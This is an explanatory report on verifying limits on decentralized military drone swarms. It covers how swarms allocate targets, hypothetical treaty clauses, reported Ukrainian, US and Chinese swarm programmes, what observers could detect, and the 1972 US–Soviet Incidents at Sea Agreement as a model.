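# Confidence-building and verification measures for decentralized military drone swarms

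## What drone swarms are and what it means to verify a limit

A drone swarm is a group of uncrewed vehicles that coordinate with one another to carry out a shared task. The vehicles may be aircraft, ships, submarines or ground vehicles. Verbruggen (2019), in *The Question of Swarms Control*, lists missions that militaries might give swarms, including overpowering air defences, engulfing warships and scouting large areas. Swarms appeal to armed forces mainly because the individual vehicles are cheap and the group can carry on after losing some of them.

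Several states now fly drone swarms in combat or in trials, which raises the question of whether rivals could agree to limit them. Any such agreement would depend on verification, which means finding out whether a state is keeping to the limit. For tanks or missiles, this mostly means finding and counting them. With a swarm, a state might also want to limit how the drones divide work among themselves.

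### How a decentralized swarm works

Some groups of drones take all their orders from one computer or one lead vehicle. In decentralized groups, each vehicle decides what to do using its own sensors and messages from nearby vehicles. Verbruggen notes that many roboticists do not count centrally directed groups as swarms. Decentralized groups need less radio bandwidth and have no single point of failure, which is useful on a battlefield where communications often break down. They are also less predictable, since each vehicle acts only on local information.

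The simplest local rules govern movement. Balázs, Vicsek and colleagues (2023), in *Decentralized traffic management of autonomous drones*, flew 100 drones inside a circle with a radius of 125 metres, each heading for a destination of its own. Every drone broadcast its position, velocity and destination to its neighbours several times a second. From the broadcasts it received, each drone's on-board computer then worked out a desired velocity as the sum of three parts:

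velocity = repulsion + friction + self-drive

Self-drive steers each drone towards its destination while avoiding the projected paths of nearby drones. Repulsion applies only when another drone comes within a set radius, and it grows in proportion to how far inside that radius the other drone is. Friction reduces velocity differences between nearby drones, which damps the oscillations that crowding would otherwise cause. The resulting orderly traffic comes from 100 computers repeating the same calculation, not from a flight plan.

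Rules of this kind keep drones apart but do not determine which drone does which task. Engineers often use an auction to assign tasks. *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) describes a widely used version. A drone's "bid" is a number that scores how well placed it is for a task, and in the simplest case the closest drone wins. Each drone stores a table of the best bid so far for every task and which drone made it.

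Suppose drones A, B, C and D fly in a line, each radio reaches only the next drone along, and there are three targets at the following distances.

| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 1 km | 4 km | 6 km |
| Drone B | 2 km | 3 km | 5 km |
| Drone C | 5 km | 2 km | 4 km |
| Drone D | 6 km | 5 km | 3 km |

1. Each drone claims its nearest target. A and B both claim target 1, C claims target 2 and D claims target 3. The drones then send their tables to their neighbours. B receives A's bid of 1 km, which beats its own 2 km, and drops target 1.
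2. B's table now shows that C holds target 2 with a bid of 2 km, which B cannot beat from 3 km away. Target 3 still looks free, because D's message has reached C but not B. B therefore claims target 3 at 5 km. In the next exchange C passes on D's bid of 3 km, and B drops target 3 as well.
3. One more exchange carries the result to both ends of the line. All four tables now agree: A has target 1, C has target 2, D has target 3, and B is spare.

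Choi and colleagues proved that, under reasonable assumptions about the scoring, the procedure always ends with no two drones assigned to the same task.

Now suppose that an air-defence gun destroys drone A. A destroyed drone sends no farewell message, so the others need some way to discover that its claim is empty. Horaira (2026), in *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims*, uses claims that fade unless their owner keeps renewing them. If a claim starts at strength L, and h is the time it takes to lose half its strength, then

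strength = L × 2^(−age / h)

After seven half-lives, when less than 1% of the original strength remains, the program treats the claim as zero. In the example, A's claim fades from B's table, target 1 becomes free again, and B claims it from 2 km away. The group has made up for its loss without an order from a person or central computer.

Simulations suggest that this kind of repair is dependable. Horaira destroyed half of a simulated swarm without warning, and at normal difficulty the survivors restored their formation in 96 to 100% of runs. A competing auction-based method with the same fading claims was at least as reliable once tuned, and repaired the formation faster. *Market-Based Replanning for Safety-Critical UAV Swarms in Search and Rescue Missions* (Giacomossi, Haglund and colleagues, 2026) reports that eight simulated drones took an average of 13 seconds to reassign a failed drone's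 tasks, and 18 seconds when two drones failed. Those times varied a good deal from run to run. The simulation relied on a central auctioneer, and radio delays could make a real swarm slower.

Poor radio links can also cause a swarm to repeat tasks. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (Lott and Honary, 2026) compared six allocation methods on four simulated robots while deleting some of their messages. When a message reporting a finished task was lost, a second robot could set off to repeat it. Two of the methods still produced stable assignments before the mission under every condition tested, while three others broke down as the links got worse. In an armed swarm, a similar fault could send two weapons at one target without any operator intending it.

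### Scale, autonomy and self-organization

The word "swarm" combines three properties that a treaty would have to treat separately. Scale is the number of armed vehicles that a state owns, deploys or launches together. Autonomy concerns which decisions the vehicles make without a human, especially the decision to attack. Self-organization concerns what the vehicles determine among themselves, such as their roles, formation or which vehicle attacks which target.

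Drone light shows can involve thousands of drones, but the drones usually don't organize themselves. EHang (2026), a Chinese drone manufacturer, reported flying 22,580 drones over Hefei from a single computer. In an earlier show of 15,947 drones, each aircraft followed a programmed flight path, according to TechRadar's *China smashes drone display world record*. Balázs and colleagues say that flights in the largest displays are scripted in advance and that the drones don't resolve conflicts among themselves in the air.

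At the other extreme, Vásárhelyi and Vicsek (2014), in *Outdoor flocking and formation flight with autonomous aerial robots*, flew at most ten drones with no central controller. Using only on-board computers and information from nearby drones, the drones avoided obstacles, followed a target and flew in grid, line and rotating ring formations. A rule that treated larger swarms as more sophisticated would rank these two cases in the wrong order.

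Operators' descriptions are not always reliable either. The record for the most drones in the air at once has since risen to 33,615, set over Sichuan in May 2026, and Guinness World Records' *Most remote controlled multirotors/drones airborne simultaneously* credits the organizers with "distributed control". That phrase could mean that the drones made some decisions jointly, or only that several computers shared the work of directing them, and counting the drones would not show which.

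Autonomy varies independently of both. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) points out that some defensive weapons on ships and trailers have long been able to identify, track and engage incoming missiles on their own. Such a weapon can attack without a human decision even if it is a single gun that coordinates with no others. But the four drones in the auction above could divide up their targets by themselves and then wait for an operator to approve each strike.

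Three hypothetical treaty clauses, one for each property, make the differences concrete. The numbers are only illustrative.

- Scale clause: no party shall own more than 10,000 armed uncrewed vehicles able to operate in a swarm, or launch more than 200 of them within one hour.
- Autonomy clause: no vehicle shall attack a target unless a human operator has approved that attack.
- Self-organization clause: operators shall assign each target to a particular vehicle. Vehicles may settle their spacing and routes among themselves, but shall not exchange targets or take them over.

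Drone B broke the self-organization clause when it took over target 1, and would have done so even if an operator had then approved the strike. If an operator had assigned target 1 to B from the start and B had struck without waiting for approval, B would have broken only the autonomy clause. Neither breach would have changed the number of drones a foreign satellite could count.

### Why states might want limits

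The main security argument for limits concerns speed. Altmann and Sauer expect autonomous weapons to spread easily, set off an arms race and make crises more dangerous. They use the Cold War idea of crisis stability. A weapon is destabilizing if, during a crisis, it gives governments a reason to attack before they have gathered reliable information and thought through the consequences. Missiles with several warheads had that effect because they increased the fear of a first strike. This put leaders under pressure to launch on warning, in the 10 to 30 minutes before enemy warheads arrived.

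Autonomous forces could leave far less time than that. Suppose two rival swarms patrol the same strait, and one classifies a sudden turn by the other as an attack and fires. The second returns fire under its own rules, and both sides may have lost dozens of vehicles before an officer reads the first alert. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* compares this with stock-market trading programs, whose interactions have caused costly surprises. Neither side can test its swarm against the other's real software, so neither can foresee how the two would interact.

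This outcome could become possible even if no state wants it. Altmann and Sauer cite Bob Work, who said in 2016, when he was US deputy secretary of defense, that the United States would delegate lethal decisions to machines only when events moved too fast for humans to react. Work added that the United States might have to reconsider if a competitor were more willing to delegate. Armed forces do have their own reason to keep humans involved, because a fast autonomous force could also destroy friendly units before anyone stopped it. But if each side's restraint depends on what it believes about the other, both would gain something from a limit that each could check.

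A serious reply to this argument is that losing uncrewed aircraft can calm a crisis. When a drone goes down, no crew is killed or captured, so a government can more easily let the matter rest. In June 2019, Iran shot down a large US surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that an estimated 150 deaths would have been disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Supporters of autonomous weapons add that a machine has no instinct for self-preservation, so it could hold its fire where a frightened soldier might shoot.

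The 2019 case is good evidence that leaders value drones and crews differently. It is weaker evidence about two autonomous forces, because the calming step was a decision that a human had hours to make. If the weapons choose the response, a human decision may come too late. Altmann and Sauer infer the risk of fast escalation from Cold War experience and the logic of the technology, not from an observed clash between swarms. The two arguments support a limit on autonomy more strongly than a limit on numbers. The case for limiting numbers rests more on surprise attack, since a state that can launch thousands of cheap weapons at once might hope to disable an opponent's defences in the first hour.

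### Confidence-building measures and verification

States can try to reduce these dangers without limiting any weapon. A confidence-building measure is an exchange of information, a rule of conduct or a similar step meant to reduce mistrust and accidents. For example, one navy might tell another that it will fly 150 drones in a certain area on Tuesday morning. The other navy is then less likely to mistake the exercise for an attack, but the first navy can still fly 1,500 drones the following week.

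Verification means checking whether a party has kept to a limit. Under the scale clause, the second navy would look for evidence, independent of the first navy's word, of whether the first had launched more than 200 armed drones within an hour. That evidence might come from national technical means (a state's own satellites, radars and listening posts) or from on-site inspection, in which foreign or international inspectors visit a base, a factory or a test range. Confidence-building measures can also help with verification. A declaration of how many drones are at each base, for example, builds some confidence by itself and gives inspectors a figure to check.

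Past agreements differ widely in how much checking they include. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, note that the Chemical Weapons Convention provides for inspections, while the first US–Soviet treaties on strategic arms left each side to rely on its own intelligence. The bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions require no formal inspections, only openness about destroying stockpiles. For military AI, Lamberth and Scharre see several possible approaches: intrusive inspections, rules about externally visible features (such as size, weight and payload), and restrictions on computing hardware.

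Visible features would help most with verifying the scale clause. The other two clauses depend largely on software, and two drones that look identical can run different programs. A drone's software can also change after an inspection, so passing one would give little assurance about what the drone runs later.

### How much verification is enough

No system of verification catches everything, so governments need a standard for what is good enough. Paul Nitze, a veteran US arms negotiator, gave the Senate an influential one in 1988, during hearings on the treaty that eliminated US and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. Nitze considered verification effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and so deny the other side the benefit of cheating. Verification could therefore be effective even if it missed violations too small to alter the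 military balance.

The standard is harder to meet for the autonomy clause than for the numerical ceiling. A few dozen hidden drones would hardly matter under a ceiling of 10,000, and a hidden stock large enough to matter would take time to build, store and supply. But if a software update can remove the need for human approval, a state could comply for years and then change its whole force shortly before an attack. Detecting the change after the first strike would establish who had cheated but leave the victim no time to respond.

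More intrusive checks could narrow that gap, but Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, political scientists quoted by Lamberth and Scharre, describe a trade-off. One side needs transparency to be sure that the other is complying, but the same transparency may reveal weaknesses that it could exploit in an arms race or a war. The fading claims described above show how sharp this trade-off can be for swarms. An inspector who reads the code to check that drones cannot take over each other's targets may also learn, sometimes from the same few lines, how long a dead drone's claim survives. An enemy with that figure would know how long a gap in the swarm stays open.

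The trade-off is hardest where permitted and forbidden activities share the same equipment. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article about limits on AI training, discusses Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's comparison of missile silos and fermenters. A silo is large, fixed and easy to recognize from above, whereas a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the building around it may hold valuable commercial secrets. Small drones are closer to the fermenter. The factories, batteries, radios and navigation software behind a drone light show have obvious military uses, even though the aircraft in the show are not weapons.

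Daley also describes how the trade-off can reinforce itself. Fear of spying leads a state to restrict access, which leaves doubt about compliance. Opponents of the agreement at home then use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which revives the fear of spying.

Early in 1963, for example, during negotiations for a complete ban on nuclear tests, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. Inspections mattered because seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but every visit was also an opportunity for espionage. Daley points out that no technical expert had derived either number from the instruments. Each was a political judgment about how much uncertainty a government should accept. The two governments also disagreed about procedures and treaty language, and the talks on a complete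 ban failed. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the one category that called for intrusive inspection.

Technical facts did constrain that argument. A state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, although how well this would work depended on the geology, the construction and the other traces the work would leave. Opponents of a ban stressed the assumptions most favourable to a cheat, while supporters stressed the difficulty of the scheme and the consequences of being caught. A scale clause for drones would lead to the same dispute. Inspectors might be able to estimate their chance of finding 500 undeclared drones in a warehouse, but the neighbouring state's government would have to decide for itself whether 500 is too many, given what it has to defend and how quickly it could respond.

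## Drone swarms in combat and in trials, 2024 to 2026

Between 2024 and 2026, Ukraine, the United States and China all used or tested groups of drones that divided some of their work among themselves, but the evidence varies in quality. Ukraine carried out coordinated attacks in combat, although most public information about them comes from one officer and the company that makes the software. The drone software company Auterion staged a demonstration for a journalist. The Pentagon has announced the aims of its control software but no results. Almost everything known about China's swarms comes from state media and the developers.

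### Ukraine's coordinated attacks

Ukrainian forces began using software from Swarmer, a local company, in about September 2024, at first to lay mines and later to attack Russian soldiers, equipment and infrastructure. The Wall Street Journal (2025) disclosed the attacks a year later, in an article republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima. A senior Ukrainian officer told the reporter that their unit had used the software more than a hundred times, usually with three drones. Other units had used it with as many as eight, and Swarmer had tested it with 25.

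In a typical attack on a trench, one reconnaissance drone flies with two others that carry small bombs. The operator gives the group a zone to search and a command to engage. The reconnaissance drone maps a route for the bombers, and the drones then determine which of them will drop its bombs and when. Three people run the mission: a planner, a drone operator and a navigator. The officer said it would take nine without the software.

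The drones coordinate by sending messages to one another at close range, which makes it harder for the enemy to interfere. Early on, the drones exchanged so much information that they overloaded their own network.

Drones that choose among themselves which one will bomb a trench would break the self-organization clause in the previous section. It is less clear whether they would also break the autonomy clause. According to To Vima, the operator gives "the command to engage when it is spotted". This could mean that the operator approves the attack after the drones find a trench, or that the operator approves in advance an attack on whatever they may find in the zone, in which case no human has looked at the target. Swarmer says that a human ultimately decides whether to pull the trigger, but its chief executive, Serhii Kupriienko, also told the reporter, "You set the target and the drones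 do the rest."

The extent of this use is also uncertain. Fink and Westlake (2026), who develop such systems, write in *NATO Drones* that Swarmer's software has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024. They do not say how many of those missions involved several drones acting together. The count may include flights by single drones, because it starts some months before the mine-laying that To Vima describes as the first deployment.

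Bob Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, said in 2025 that the Ukrainian operations fell short of what many would consider a full swarm, which might involve hundreds of drones reacting together. *Drone Swarms* (2026), an analysis in the Ukrainian military publication Militarnyi, still described the combat deployments as tactical and cited the same numbers of three, eight and 25.

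Ukraine also flies groups of drones with much less autonomy. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes cargo flights to the front, in which an operator marks an area on a map and the system calculates routes that keep the drones from colliding. The drones take off one after another and fly to the area without GPS, and the operator takes manual control in the final minutes. One battalion doubled its deliveries within a month. The ministry does not mention the drones making any decisions among themselves, or say how many fly in a group.

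### Auterion's demonstration against a tank

Auterion held its demonstration on a farm in Maryland, with a working Cold War British tank as the target. Katrina Manson of Bloomberg watched, and InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026) is a Ukrainian translation of her report.

Five small quadcopters, carrying chalk in place of explosives, took off and formed a V. On a handheld screen, the operator enlarged the picture from the lead drone's camera and marked five patches of pixels on a tank. The operator then lifted a safety cover and pressed one button. Each drone then steered towards its own patch, and would have followed the tank if it had moved. The drones flew the last 200 metres by themselves and hit the side of the tank one after another.

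A human therefore chose the target, the aim points and the moment of attack. The drones may have needed very little coordination with one another. Auterion's technology includes local radio links between drones, but a drone can track a patch of pixels with only a camera and a processor, so each could have flown its final approach without communicating with the others.

Manson does not say how each drone was assigned its aim point. The operator may have matched drones to points, or the software may have done it, perhaps with an auction like the one described earlier. If each aim point counts as a target, assignment by the operator would comply with the self-organization clause and assignment by the software would not, though an observer in the field would have seen the same five impacts either way.

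This is better evidence than a company video because an outsider saw it. But Auterion chose the field, the target and the conditions, and the demonstration shows little about how the drones would perform if they were jammed or a crew shot back.

Lorenz Meier, Auterion's chief executive, says that drones with the company's technology have carried out 6,000 autonomous strikes in Ukraine, and that hundreds of later strikes used software that helps to recognize targets. A representative of the Ukrainian armed forces said they were unable to comment. The drones attacked individually, so the figure, even if correct, is evidence about autonomy but not about swarming. Meier adds that a human commander always checks a target the software has selected, although the technology could already carry out the whole process without a human.

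### The Pentagon's software and its planned command

The Pentagon is developing the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, software meant to let one operator command a mixed fleet of uncrewed vehicles in several domains, such as air and sea. The project began in January 2026, and the Pentagon will announce the results when it ends. These details come from *Pentagon Announces Development of Software to Control Drone Swarms* (2026), an article by the Russian state outlet Sputnik that quotes a Pentagon statement. Sputnik does not report how many vehicles would be involved, how they would communicate, or what they would decide for themselves. Its description fits both software that sends each vehicle its own orders and software that gives the whole fleet a goal to divide up.

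Swarm Forge is a Pentagon competition for autonomous swarms with 27 selected participants. At its launch in early 2026, drones running Auterion's systems destroyed three inflatable tanks in a coordinated attack at a National Guard base in Florida. InternetUA describes this as Auterion's first swarm strike with live explosives. In the competition's trials, the software may find and attack a target, but a human commander confirms the choice.

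In the June round, the drones had to tell military vehicles from civilian ones, and some proposed attacking white Chevrolet pickup trucks parked outside the designated area. The commanders rejected these targets at the confirmation step. A defence official, who spoke anonymously, thought the drones had fallen back on earlier training, in which they had learned to identify white Toyota pickups in a desert. The official also said that the Pentagon had not yet found a company that could do everything it needed.

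The trials are small, but the Pentagon's reorganization plans point to much larger forces. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. It would be the twelfth US combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*), on a level with the headquarters that run US operations in Europe or the Pacific. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a memo of 30 November calls for the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027. The Pentagon is to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January.

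The memo describes the command's mission as working with industry to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and "winning the cost exchange", which means using weapons that cost less than what the enemy must spend or lose in response. Congress must authorize a new combatant command, but the memo notes that Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress does not pass legislation.

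Each service will set up a component of the new command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026). The Army is also creating its own Futures and Autonomous Systems Command, according to *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (Scanlon, 2026).

None of these announcements includes the number of drones the United States intends to field. They are evidence that it plans to field more than a few experimental units, since a government would be unlikely to create a four-star headquarters and new military careers in robotics for so few. They provide much less evidence of how far the Pentagon wants its drones to organize themselves.

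### China's reported swarms

China has publicized the largest numbers. In January 2026, state television reported that one soldier had controlled more than 200 drones in a test by the National University of Defence Technology, which NDTV describes as affiliated with the armed forces. The drones were fixed-wing. Xiang Xiaojia, a researcher at the university, said they could plan their own routes when jammed (DroneXL, 2026).

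A different system, Atlas, appeared on state television in March. It comes from the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC) and consists of a launch vehicle, a command vehicle and a support vehicle. CCTV's *China-Drone Swarm Operations System* (2026) describes a test in which Atlas faced three similar-looking targets, identified one as a command vehicle, and launched drones that struck it. The launch vehicle holds 48 fixed-wing drones and releases one every three seconds. The stated capacity is up to 96 drones per operator, but CCTV does not say how many flew in the test.

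The drones reportedly share information and adjust their positions as they fly. In the footage, an engineer says the swarm has "autonomously identified" the command vehicle and will carry out "an autonomous strike". CCTV does not say whether anyone approved the strike.

CETC's engineers said on state television that the drones can complete the mission together when jammed, "even with zero signal". Hosford (2026), in *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion*, finds this somewhat more credible because China's civilian sector has made similar claims about autonomous control. That is fairly weak support, since the civilian claims also need testing.

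"Zero signal" is also ambiguous. If jamming cuts only the link to the operator, the drones can still exchange bids and take over the tasks of any that are lost. If it also cuts the links between drones, they can no longer bid. Each drone would have to follow a plan loaded before launch, rely on the last message it received, or watch its neighbours with a camera. If claims on tasks fade with time, the drones could eventually treat every silent neighbour as lost, and several might go for the same target. The Chinese accounts do not specify which links the testers jammed or how many drones finished the mission.

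CETC itself has been more cautious in print. *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang, 2026) summarizes an article in which the company says that swarms of identical drones can recover on their own from losses, broken communications and interference. But the company concedes that mixed swarms still struggle in heavily contested environments and that resistance to jamming needs further breakthroughs. It also complains of hype in the industry. A manufacturer has little reason to invent weaknesses, so these admissions deserve more weight than the television footage.

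The table sets the four programmes side by side.

| | Ukraine (Swarmer) | Auterion tank demonstration | Pentagon (Orchestrator) | China (Atlas and university test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | Usually 3 and up to 8 in combat; 25 in tests | 5 | Not announced | Up to 96 per operator (Atlas); more than 200 (university) |
| Operator's decisions | Search zone and command to engage | Target, five aim points, moment of attack | Commands the fleet; details not announced | One person controls the group; approval of strikes not described |
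| Drones' decisions | Which drone bombs, and when | Steering over the last 200 metres | Not announced | Reportedly formation, target recognition and routes when jammed |
| Communication | Short-range messages between drones | Video from lead drone to operator; local links between drones | Not announced | Network between drones; details not published |
| Evidence | Combat, described by an officer and the company | Company demonstration, seen by a journalist | Official statement of aims | State media and developers |

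### What a foreign observer could have seen

A rival government that had watched these programmes with satellites, radar and radio receivers would have had five kinds of observation to work with.

| Observation | Limit it bears on | When a remotely piloted group would look the same |
|---|---|---|
| Airframes | Scale | Whenever both use the same model of drone |
| Launchers | Scale | Whenever both use the same launcher |
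| Radio emissions | Autonomy and self-organization | When the swarm keeps a link open to its operator, or the pilots use cables |
| Formation | Self-organization | When the pilots follow routes planned in advance |
| Timing of attacks | Autonomy and self-organization | When the pilots work to a shared schedule |

Atlas would be the easiest of the four to count. Its launcher is a large military vehicle with a known capacity, so an observer who found five in satellite images would know they could hold 240 drones. If all five fired together at the advertised rate, they would exceed the scale clause's limit of 200 launches an hour two minutes after the first launch. The observer could roughly estimate the maximum size of a sudden attack from the number of launchers, as long as they could also judge how quickly the crews could reload.

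Other launchers are much harder to recognize. DZYNE, an American company, sells a swarm that travels in and launches from a standard 40-foot shipping container. According to StrategyPage's *Air Weapons* (2026), the container holds about a hundred drones, and a 10-foot version holds 16. In June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with 117 small drones that it had hidden deep inside Russia. Militarnyi notes that those drones did not act as a collective, but this makes no difference for a scale limit, which concerns the number of drones rather than how they are controlled.

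Even the scale clause depends partly on software, because it covers only armed vehicles that can operate in a swarm. The count also has to include ground vehicles. Swarmer has agreed to buy Ratel Robotics, which makes uncrewed ground vehicles, for up to $224 million, as Militarnyi reported in *Swarmer Acquires Ukrainian UGV Manufacturer Ratel Robotics* (2026).

Radar can help once the drones are flying. *China's state television airs rare footage of PLA anti-drone laser, microwave equipment* (Feng, 2026) describes a Chinese air-defence drill in which radar detected a dense swarm approaching at extremely low altitude. Counting the drones in a swarm is harder than detecting it, and Feng does not say whether the radar could distinguish individual drones. The defenders were also expecting an attack on their own training ground, whereas a foreign radar would have to operate from much further away.

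Radio traffic would be the most useful thing to observe when checking the autonomy limit. A pilot who steers a drone by radio needs a steady video feed from it and must send commands back. If that traffic stops and the drone still hits a moving vehicle, the drone has probably guided itself. A receiver near the Maryland farm might have detected such a silence over the last 200 metres. But the operator had approved the attack before the silence began, so it would have shown the observer who was steering, not who had decided to attack. Radio silence also doesn't rule out a human pilot, because a drone can be flown through a fibre-optic cable.

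An outsider could just as easily make the reverse mistake. Atlas may well send pictures to its operator throughout an attack, but someone who recorded the signal could not tell whether the operator was approving each strike or only watching. In Swarm Forge, the commanders' most important decision was to reject the pickup trucks as targets, but an outside observer would have seen only drones flying past parked vehicles.

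Timing has similar limits. An operator may have considered each strike separately even if they all land within a second or two. In Auterion's case, a single button press authorized all five impacts, and the interval between the first and last depended on the drones' spacing and speed, not on how long the operator had spent choosing the aim points.

Self-organization is the hardest of the three to observe because, as Militarnyi points out, drones that follow synchronized plans without communicating may look similar from the ground. Russia's mass attacks, for example, combine hundreds of long-range drones with decoys, on varied routes and at varied altitudes. The drones generally fly assigned routes, and Militarnyi finds no public evidence that they renegotiate targets or reorganize after losses, though people routinely call the attacks swarms.

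Ukraine's own drone groups would be just as hard to tell apart by radar. A radar that picked up three drones on their way to the front could be tracking a Swarmer attack or a cargo flight. The differences that matter for a treaty appear near the end of the flight, when an operator takes manual control of the cargo drones, while armed drones select which of them will drop its bombs. By then the drones may be too low over the battlefield for the radar to detect.

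Messages between the drones would be a better clue. Swarmer's early version overloaded its network, and a nearby receiver might have detected that much traffic even if it couldn't decode it. But heavy traffic would show only that the drones were exchanging something. Drones that just report their positions to avoid collisions also transmit constantly, and the self-organization clause allows that.

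The strongest outward sign of self-organization would be a change of plan after a loss. If the other drones exchange a burst of messages after one is shot down, and one that was heading elsewhere turns towards the lost drone's target, self-organization is a likely explanation. But a pilot or a central computer could also have ordered the turn. To notice the change at all, an observer would need to track individual drones before and after the loss and know which targets they had been heading for. This is one reason researchers have turned to inferring a swarm's rules from its movements.

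## The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement

Satellites and radio receivers can reveal little about how a swarm makes decisions. Some agreements avoid this problem by restricting only behaviour that the other side can see for itself. In the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for how their warships and military aircraft would operate near each other on and over the high seas. The agreement did not limit the size of either navy or provide for inspectors, yet officers on both sides came to regard it as a success.

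### Harassment in the 1960s

Until the mid-1960s, most confrontations between US and Soviet warships took place near the Soviet coast. The Soviet Navy then began to operate on all the world's oceans, where its ships harassed American aircraft carriers as they launched planes or took on supplies. Soviet crews aimed weapons at American ships, fired flares and used searchlights to blind the men on watch. The naval historian David Winkler describes these methods in *Conflict and Cooperation* (Naval History and Heritage Command, 1996). Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, who later headed the US Navy, had confronted a Soviet frigate in the Baltic in 1962. He called such encounters a "running game of chicken", though he admitted that both sides played it. Soviet officers complained that American warplanes flew low over their ships and shadowed their cargo vessels.

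On 10 May 1967, the US destroyer Walker collided with a Soviet destroyer in the Sea of Japan, and the next day with another Soviet ship. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) says the Walker had been trying to stop Soviet ships from disrupting flights from an American carrier. The damage was slight, but Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, suggested that US captains might be allowed to open fire in such cases. *U.S.-China Maritime Confidence Building* (Griffiths, 2010) quotes the response of Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, the commander of the Soviet Navy, who said it was not hard to imagine what might happen if warships began shooting whenever they collided.

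Washington proposed talks in April 1968. A month later, a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea while making close passes over an American carrier, killing its whole crew. Moscow still did not accept the proposal until November 1970. Stanley Weeks, in a chapter of Goldblat's *Maritime Security* (1992), attributes the acceptance to the growing number of serious confrontations and to the general improvement in relations known as détente.

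A Soviet captain told one of the American negotiators that his navy had another reason to want the agreement. The Soviet fleet had grown so quickly that officers in their early thirties were commanding its new missile ships, and their superiors feared that some lacked the maturity and skill to handle a ship at close quarters. The American recalled this conversation two decades later, so the details may not be exact. If the account is right, the Soviet Navy wanted the agreement partly to control its own captains.

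Naval officers and diplomats from both sides negotiated in Moscow in October 1971 and in Washington the following May. They disagreed mainly about whether to set a fixed minimum distance between ships, and between ships and aircraft, as the Soviet delegation wanted. The Americans refused because they wanted to get close enough to collect intelligence, and because a fixed distance might set a precedent for separate negotiations on the law of the sea. Both delegations were content to leave out submerged submarines. Gorshkov and the US Navy secretary, John Warner, signed the agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972. It set no fixed distances.

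### What the agreement requires

The agreement adds to the international regulations for preventing collisions, which govern matters such as which ship gives way and what lights it shows. Its main provisions are these:

- Ships must stay well clear of one another to avoid the risk of collision. They must not hinder a formation, or a ship that is launching aircraft or taking on supplies. A ship may follow and watch another, but without "embarrassing or endangering" it.
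- Ships and aircraft must not simulate attacks, for example by aiming guns or missiles at the other side. Ships must not launch objects towards passing ships or shine searchlights on their bridges, and aircraft must not perform aerobatics over ships.
- Ships in sight of each other must signal their intentions with recognized flags, lights and sounds. They must also signal when they are exercising with a submerged submarine.
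- Each side must give notice, normally three to five days ahead, of activities that could endanger ships or aircraft, such as missile firings. It does so through the warnings that all mariners and pilots receive.
- The two navies exchange information about incidents through the naval attachés at their embassies, and meet once a year to review how the agreement is working.

At the first annual meeting, in 1973, the two sides extended the ban on simulated attacks to cover merchant and fishing ships. They added a voice radio channel in 1987 and a rule against the dangerous use of lasers in 1988. A committee kept discussing fixed distances but never agreed on any, so captains still have to judge what "well clear" means.

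### Why it needed no inspectors

Almost everything the agreement forbids happens close to the other side's ships or aircraft, so the endangered crew can see it directly. A captain who has to swerve to avoid a Soviet destroyer, for example, can confirm that it was there without an inspector. Checking what a ship carries is much harder. Hervé Coutau-Bégarie, another contributor to Goldblat's volume, describes tests by independent scientists on a Soviet cruiser in 1989. Even on board, their detectors could not reliably establish whether its missiles were nuclear.

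After a near miss, a crew may still misjudge the cause, since harassment, poor seamanship and a steering fault by the other ship can look alike. The attachés and the yearly meetings let the two navies resolve such questions in private. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes an example from April 1980, when the US Navy protested to the Soviet naval attaché in Washington. It accused Soviet ships and aircraft of breaking the rules six times in eight days around the USS Harlan County, which was observing a Soviet exercise in the Barents Sea.

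After two more incidents, US commanders considered postponing the yearly meeting, due in Moscow on 12 May. A Pentagon legal adviser objected that the meeting was the proper place to seek redress, and the delegation went. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan had damaged relations, and the Soviet officers kept reminding the Americans that the Soviet navy had not invaded anyone.

John Lehman, the US Navy secretary, said in 1983 that the Soviets had stopped certain types of harassment after the Americans raised them at a yearly meeting, and that the US Navy had changed how its aircraft approached Soviet bombers after Soviet complaints. Weeks thinks it helped that the talks were confidential and involved only two countries, because neither side had an audience to impress.

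### What the incident counts show

Pedrozo cites Eric McVadon, a retired US rear admiral, as saying that incidents fell from 100 to 40 a year within two years of the agreement taking effect. Weeks, citing US official papers, gives much lower counts for earlier years, with 24 significant incidents in 1965 and 33 in 1966. Either the number had tripled by 1972 or McVadon's figure includes less serious events.

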